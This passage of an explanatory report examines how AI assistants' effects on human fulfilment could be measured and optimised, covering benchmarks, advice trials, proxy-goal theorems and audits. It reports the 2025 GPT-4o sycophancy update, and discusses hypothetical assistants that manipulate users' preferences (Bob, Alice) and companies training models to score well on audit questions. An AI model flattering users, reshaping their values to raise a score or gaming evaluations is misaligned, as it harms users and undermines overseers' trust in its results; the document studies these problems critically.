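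Some failures appeared only after several turns. One model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told the user to decline it when pressed for a definite answer. An assistant could easily do the same to Amara and still get full marks on a test that scored only its first reply.

ImpactBench covers self-realisation better than Gloo's benchmark does, and the models did badly on it. On learning and skill development, they showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16.3%. For agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. Models often did a student's analysis or recommended a decision when the user's own reasoning mattered. In emotional conversations, they avoided inviting users to keep talking only 1.7% of the time.

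The validation is also more thorough. The majority view of an outside panel matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, although the panel's members barely agreed with one another on some metrics. But the simulated users are meant to put models under pressure, so the failure rates don't show how often the failures happen in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab calls its metrics behavioural proxies and says that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

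### Following people after they take the advice

The UK AI Security Institute ran the largest of the recent trials, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). A representative UK sample of 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had been given tips on hobbies. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice.

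Following the advice didn't make people better off than chatting about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and satisfaction into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At follow-up it scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any average benefit over casual chat was probably tiny.

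People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who ignored it. This doesn't show that the advice helped, because the corresponding gap in the hobby group was larger, at 0.17. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change their lives, or more inclined to tell researchers that things are going well.

This trial can't show that AI advice is useless. Everybody in it talked to an AI, so if any friendly conversation helps, both groups gained. The follow-up also came very soon, after only two or three weeks. If Amara had taken advice to accept the job abroad, she would still have been packing at the follow-up, aware of the drawbacks but a year away from the achievement.

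### Six weeks with a coaching app

A smaller trial, which did have a group without the product, found benefits. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, studied 486 students at three American colleges. Half, chosen at random, got an app called Flourish, in which a chatbot discusses the user's mood and suggests activities such as complimenting someone. The others went on a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than the others did. Their loneliness had fallen faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience had grown more. Their scores on Diener's Flourishing Scale held steady, while the control group's fell slightly.

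The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. It also had no significant effect on academic self-efficacy, which is students' confidence that they can do well in their studies and the closest the trial came to measuring achievement.

There are several reasons for caution. The *p*-values for the main benefits lie between .020 and .047. With eight main outcomes, the simplest correction for multiple tests would require a value below about .006. None of the *p*-values is that low, although nearly all the results are in the same direction. Students who had just received a "science-based well-being app" may also have expected to feel better, and Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, who also led the experiments on AI companions and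 loneliness, advises the company and holds shares in it. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

The two trials don't contradict each other. The students used their app for six weeks and it sent them towards other people, while the British participants had one conversation. The comparison groups also differed, so if talking to a supportive chatbot about anything lifts people's mood, that effect would be included in the student trial's result but subtracted from the British trial's.

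### Whether knowing the user helps

Developers often assume that AI advice does more good when it is tailored to the person. In the British trial, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05 compared with impersonal advice, but well-being was still no higher than in the hobby group.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2026) tested personalisation by having 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Each person's chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, had a summary of a long survey about them, or had no information about them. Personalisation made no difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or to their confidence in their own abilities. Repetition mattered more, as people in all three groups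 felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful as the days went by.

By the end of the study, people who had used the impersonal chatbot or the one with a memory had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had the survey summary didn't show this drop, though their difference from the impersonal group was statistically significant only for experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a summary feels more like a machine and so less like a replacement for a friend, but this is a guess. The study also had no group that used no AI, so we can't tell whether the chatbots caused the drop. Answering questions about their relationships for five days might have been enough to make people warier of asking for help.

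None of the three trials measured all the parts of fulfilment:

| Trial | Comparison group | Last measurement | Outcomes closest to fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | AI chat about hobbies | 2–3 weeks after one conversation | One combined well-being score |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list, no app | End of six weeks' use | Loneliness, belonging, Flourishing Scale, academic self-efficacy |
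| Akbulut and colleagues | AI without personal details | Fifth day of use | Comfort asking people for advice, general self-efficacy |

### What a decisive trial needs

A decisive trial needs a group that doesn't use AI for advice. VanderWeele and Teubner want people who use AI to consider what else they could have done with the time, such as seeing friends, playing sport or reading a good book. A trial with such a group accounts for these alternatives, because the group's members spend the time as they normally would. A third group that chats to an AI about hobbies would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having someone or something to talk to.

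Such a group is getting harder to find. Surveys that Akbulut and colleagues cite put daily AI use at about a quarter of American adults and over half of British ones. That affects how many people a trial needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group. If 30% of the control group use a similar assistant anyway and benefit as much, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.07 and the trial needs 3,200 per group, before allowing for dropouts.

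An evaluation also needs months of follow-up, ideally a year or more, because careers, friendships and skills change slowly. VanderWeele and Teubner note that some products may help up to a point and then do harm, such as an app that teaches a shy teenager to hold a conversation but then replaces his conversations with people. To find that point, evaluators could randomly assign people different amounts of use. They should also measure people again after taking the assistant away, to see whether any gains last.

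Each part of fulfilment needs its own measure. Suppose a career assistant raises achievement by 0.20 standard deviations, lowers relationships by 0.15 and leaves self-realisation unchanged. The average effect across the three is under 0.02, which even a very large trial would probably miss, although the product has changed people's lives considerably. VanderWeele and Teubner recommend randomised trials and suggest using VanderWeele's 12-question measure in them. But they argue that people flourish less if they hand over their reasoning, creativity and relationships to AI, and the 12 questions don't cover reasoning or creativity. An evaluator would have to add goals that participants set before being assigned to groups, tasks they do without the AI, a scale for personal growth, and separate questions about contact with people and with machines.

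Even this design misses effects on people who never use the product. If half the students in a hall of residence spend their evenings with a chatbot, the other half have fewer people to eat with, and a comparison between the two halves will make the chatbot look better than it is. VanderWeele and Teubner acknowledge that such effects are harder to study. One solution is to randomise whole halls instead of individual students, though this takes many more participants.

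A trial of this size is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers will keep using benchmarks. But evaluators could use a single trial to check those benchmarks. They would randomly give each person one of several assistants with very different scores on ImpactBench or Gloo's benchmark, then see whether the people with higher-scoring assistants ended up more fulfilled.

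## Using a fulfilment score as an AI system's goal

A score can describe people's lives well and still make a bad goal for an AI system. Even if a score leaves out relationships, a statistician can use it to find out roughly who is fulfilled, because people who do well in the other parts usually have good relationships too. But a system trained to raise the score isn't rewarded for preserving that link, and may help people achieve more in ways that make them lose their friends. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable once people start aiming at it.

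### A score that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which pursuing an incomplete goal is sure to do harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one, and the robot keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

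Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

Suppose Tomas has twelve free hours a week, which he divides between restoring a boat (achievement), seeing friends (relationships) and learning to paint (self-realisation). The true value of his week is the sum of the square roots of the hours, so each extra hour on something adds less than the one before. He starts with 2, 6 and 4 hours:

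true value = √2 + √6 + √4 ≈ 5.86

A planning assistant tries to maximise a proxy that leaves out friends, √2 + √4 ≈ 3.41, and gradually moves his time:

| Boat | Friends | Painting | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.41 | 5.86 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises at every step. True value also rises at first, peaks when Tomas splits his time equally, and then falls well below its starting level. An evaluator who stopped after the second row would conclude that the proxy was a safe goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in a simulated recommender that was optimized for advertising revenue and engagement quality but not for content diversity or community well-being.

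Tomas's loss is limited because he can't spend less than zero hours with friends. The second theorem gives two conditions under which losses have no limit, so the robot will eventually push the person below any level of value we name. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as can happen when gains bring diminishing returns. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh everything gained. Relationships may meet this second condition better than hours do, since neglecting a marriage can lead to years of litigation.

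The theorems assume that the robot never stops and nobody changes its goal, so they don't establish how soon harm would begin in practice. However, they show that a more powerful optimiser won't fix an incomplete score. This is also a concern for Ruan and colleagues' reward, which has no separate term for achievement.

One remedy is to forbid the assistant to change anything the proxy omits. If Tomas keeps his six hours with friends and splits the rest equally between the boat and painting, his true value is 5.91, slightly better than before. A less strict remedy is to set a floor, or minimum, on time with friends. With a floor of three hours, the assistant would give 4.5 hours each to the boat and painting, for a true value of about 5.97. But a floor of one hour gives only 5.69, which is worse than having no assistant. Even a well-chosen floor needs a good measure of what it protects, because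 three hours of sitting next to a friend while both look at their phones would satisfy this one.

Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can gain if the proxy always includes the attributes where a small increase would do the most good. For Tomas, these are the boat and painting at first, so the proxy that later harms him is the right one to start with. Once he has less time for friends than for the other two, somebody has to notice and put friends back into the proxy. The proof assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. The second assumption is doubtful if damage to friendships takes a year to show and the developer releases a new model every few months.

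### Quick signals in place of slow outcomes

Even a complete score would be hard to train on, because fulfilment takes months or years to change. If Amara is more fulfilled a year from now, it will be hard to tell which of several hundred conversations with an assistant helped. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful and immediate.

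OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

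OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used in training. A trial like that can't easily show that approval is a poor guide to what helps people, because a more flattering model gets better ratings in both training and the trial.

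OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first notice about the withdrawal, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it helps less with changes they stop minding, such as losing touch with friends.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest replaced a slow outcome with faster ones. Its engineers wanted recommendations that would bring people back to the site over the following weeks, but return visits were too rare and too delayed to train on directly. Among people who had hardly used Pinterest for two weeks, only about 4% became regular users over the next two. The engineers therefore searched about a thousand candidate signals for behaviour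 within a visit that predicted this change. Given a random pair of people, one who became a regular user and one who didn't, their model could identify the future regular about 65–70% of the time.

Several plausible signals were misleading. Clicking on many images seemed to predict regular use, but the relationship reversed when the engineers accounted for how many images people had seen. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were more reliable signals. The engineers also penalised recommendations that people opened and left within a second. This improved overall results on the home page, but less active users began to use the site less, so the engineers shortened the limit to half a second for them. The revised version raised total time spent by 0.35%.

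Wang and colleagues could correct their mistake because their experiments measured return visits as well as the proxies. Developers who want to train on fulfilment would need the same kind of check, but their outcome would be much slower and noisier than return visits. They also couldn't reuse Pinterest's rewards, because Pinterest's "long-term value" means users coming back and staying longer, which a lonely person might do because their life is going badly.

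OpenAI's stated aims go beyond engagement but still include it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. The company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But someone may also return every day because they no longer make decisions without the assistant.

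A statement of aims also differs from a list of what training rewards. OpenAI's account of the failed update comes closer to such a list. Its examples are whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the company's written rules for its models. None of these directly measures what happens to the user afterwards.

### Changing people to suit the score

A system can also raise a score by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this by modifying a standard model of AI decisions. The standard model has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. In the modified version, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

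Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. His original self rates the first exposure at −100, and his new self rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three exposures are the better plan:

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

So a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, although he objected at the start.

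Alice's case is closer to ordinary life. She asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's goal is her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but feeling content. She might score higher on a life satisfaction scale than before, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

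Planning further ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. It gives a system time to recover the cost of converting Bob, but it also exposes the cost of clickbait, which attracts people today and makes them distrust the site later. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a flaw in each:

| Judgement the system tries to satisfy | What goes wrong |
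|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, as with Alice |
| The person's at the start | People stay tied to values they might have outgrown |
| The judgements they would have made without the system | The system can't help them develop better values, and may still influence them badly |
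| The person's at each moment, but without changing how their values develop | The system can often do little or nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One judgement that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which one is correct |
| Every judgement they could come to make, all of which must favour the system over its absence | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

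Serving a person's original wishes can even make that person miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system with his original ambition as its goal would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him from quitting.

These deliberately simple examples show that a system can have an incentive to change people, but not how often real systems do so. There is some evidence that chatbots can shift people's standards. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their human relationships, though nobody had trained the chatbot to do this.

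How easily an AI system can raise a fulfilment score by lowering people's standards depends on what the score measures. If Amara learns to expect less of her friends, her rating of her friendships goes up, but the number of people who would look after her if she were ill stays the same. Factual indicators like this number therefore give a system less reason to lower her standards, but they also don't account for her preferences if she has good reasons for wanting fewer, closer friends.

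Banning all influence would rule out teachers and therapists as well as manipulators. It could also preserve bad values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to people's past preferences could slow down a whole society's moral development. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that any system people use regularly will shape what they want, so developers should govern that influence. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. Approval on reflection isn't enough, because Bob, as a conspiracy theorist, would approve of what had happened to him. Requiring good evidence helps more in his case than in Amara's, since she may lose interest in her choir without believing anything false.

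### People who adopt the score

A fulfilment score can change people's values even if no AI system is trying to raise it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners to meet the daily step targets on their fitness trackers. They probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but walking was the only one of the three they had a clear number for.

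The philosopher Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when people with rich or still-developing values find a simplified version of them in their surroundings and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to themselves. For example, prospective American law students once had to compare schools with different missions, such as corporate work or serving poor communities, which meant asking themselves what they wanted from a legal career. After a magazine began ranking the schools, many students simply tried to get into the highest-ranked one.

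Using a number while keeping it under review isn't value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy can aim for 8,000 steps a day, check after three months whether they feel better, and drop the target if they don't. But a person can also keep describing their values in the old way while using the number to decide what to do. Amara might still say that she values deep friendship, but if an app gives her a weekly relationships score based on hours of contact, she may start choosing long phone calls with acquaintances over a short visit to her sister.

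Nguyen's main objection is that a standard number can't fit a particular person. People learn which goals suit them by trying them and noticing how their lives go. Nguyen took up rock climbing and, like most beginners, at first tried to climb ever harder routes, but found this miserable. Looking for the most elegant and interesting routes, and climbing them with as much control as possible, was restorative. A climber who had accepted the difficulty scale as the measure of success might have concluded that climbing itself didn't suit them.

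Nguyen accepts that value capture is sometimes worthwhile despite its harms, since a clear target can get people to exercise who otherwise wouldn't. But the harms seem especially great for a fulfilment score, because it is meant to cover someone's whole life and not just their exercise. Individualised measures such as SEIQoL reduce the problem by letting people choose the areas of life themselves, though even a list they chose can become a set of targets if an app displays it every morning.

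### A mode that people choose

In a position paper, Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term well-being. People would have to switch it on, and the ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising. The paper does not test such a mode. Its evidence includes the British trial in which most people followed an AI system's advice but were no better off for it.

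The mode's developers would have to make three choices that training on immediate approval now makes by default:

- **When to measure.** Instead of asking whether people like a reply, developers would look at later outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals.
- **Whose interests count.** The system would still serve the user, but with limits on harm to other people and to the stock of facts that people share.
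- **How the assistant behaves.** Users would pick a role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it.

The paper gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who rarely replies. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer the first time. After a month of such answers, the person may have put off facing the obvious, but no rating of a single reply would show that harm.

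Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to train for the longer term. Developers could reward features of a reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging someone to see another person's point of view. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding option is to compare whole series of conversations by the regret or clarity people report at the end. The first two methods bring back the problem of quick signals. A model that predicts regret is another proxy, and a system trained against it may learn to produce conversations that only look as if they will end well.

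Measuring later doesn't solve the problem of changing values either. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, regret is a judgement made at the end, and Alice feels none. To count her case as a failure, developers would need to record what she originally asked for and compare it with what happened. They could also compare her with similar people who hadn't used the mode, to see whether people's standards usually fall that far.

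In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) set out a broader version of the same ambition. They compare today's safety research to psychology when it studied mainly illness, and argue that preventing harm doesn't by itself produce systems that help people live well. They want AI systems to support "user-authored" flourishing, in which people and communities decide for themselves what a good life is. They also want many independent bodies to oversee these systems, so that no single company's view of flourishing prevails. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper isn't a statement of company policy.

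Letting users write their own goals avoids the crudest mistake, which is training one list of goods into an assistant that a billion people use. It doesn't remove the need for measurement. If Amara writes that she wants to "bring out courage in shy singers", the developer still needs some sign that this is happening, and any sign can become a bad target. She may also write down a goal she absorbed from the assistant. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours fitting systems to individuals but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of what its users want.

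### Consent and paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. An assistant optimised for well-being can be accused of this because it will sometimes resist what its user asks for. Critics can reasonably say that a company should not decide that an adult needs more friends. VanderWeele's questionnaire may be a good way to study a population, but using it doesn't give a developer the authority to correct people who score low.

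The usual reply is that people can agree to be challenged, as when they hire a coach. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them live up to their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals. Anderson and colleagues rely on the same idea when they make their mode optional and let users overrule it. They add that ordinary assistants aren't neutral, because training on approval and engagement already affects how people's lives go, usually without any audit of those effects.

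This reply answers the charge that any well-being mode must be paternalistic, but Alice's case shows how hard it is to apply. If she can cancel her instruction whenever she likes, it won't help on the evenings she made it for, but if she can't, the assistant will be refusing to order food that an adult has asked for. A delay that she chose beforehand might be a fair compromise. She could have the assistant wait half an hour before ordering junk food, then order it if she still wanted it.

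Consent is weaker evidence when the system has already influenced the person giving it. Bob would agree to more conspiracy theories after seeing the first few. Developers should ask for consent before people have used a mode for long, and perhaps ask again after they have taken a break from it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can also steer people. A button marked "well-being" is hard to refuse, and a more honest label would state what the mode rewards.

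Nguyen adds that people can consent to value capture and still be harmed by it, much as they can click "agree" on a software licence without any say in its terms. The harm comes from values that don't fit the person, and consent doesn't change that. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people. If a coaching mode advises Amara to spend less time on her choir, it will also affect twenty singers who never chose to use it. These are good reasons to include limits on harm to others, as Anderson and colleagues do, and to let users edit the goals as well as accept or reject the mode.

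### Keeping the score for audits

A more cautious approach is to measure people's fulfilment but keep the results out of training. Anderson and colleagues suggest following up with volunteers days or weeks later, using their answers at first only to evaluate systems, and for training only after researchers have validated them. A score that no system has been trained to raise should keep more of the validity it had in ordinary surveys.

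Auditing a system with a fulfilment score, instead of training on it, can still change how the system behaves if a bad result makes developers find the cause and fix it. Critics could object, with some force, that this wastes the best available information about what helps people and leaves developers training on approval in the meantime. Auditing is slower than training on the score directly, but the delay gives people a chance to notice when the score is wrong.

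Using audits to choose which system to release also optimizes for the score to some extent. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best audit result. If half of the variation in results comes from real differences between versions and half from random error, and both follow bell curves, then on average about half of the winner's apparent lead will be error. The lead is exaggerated less when there are only a few versions to choose from, and testing the winner again on new people gives an unbiased estimate of its quality.

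Publishing the results can do more damage. Nguyen cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, whose makers issued it with a long report explaining how much it oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for a higher rank, although ranking higher brought no direct reward. AI companies might compete in the same way over a public ranking of fulfilment scores, and train their models to do well on the test questions. Auditors could make this harder by keeping some questions secret, changing them from year to year and interviewing some users at length.

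A fulfilment audit also needs the power to stop a release. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with the 2025 update, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. A fulfilment audit would also need a rule, set before the results come in, for how large a loss in any one part is enough to block a release.
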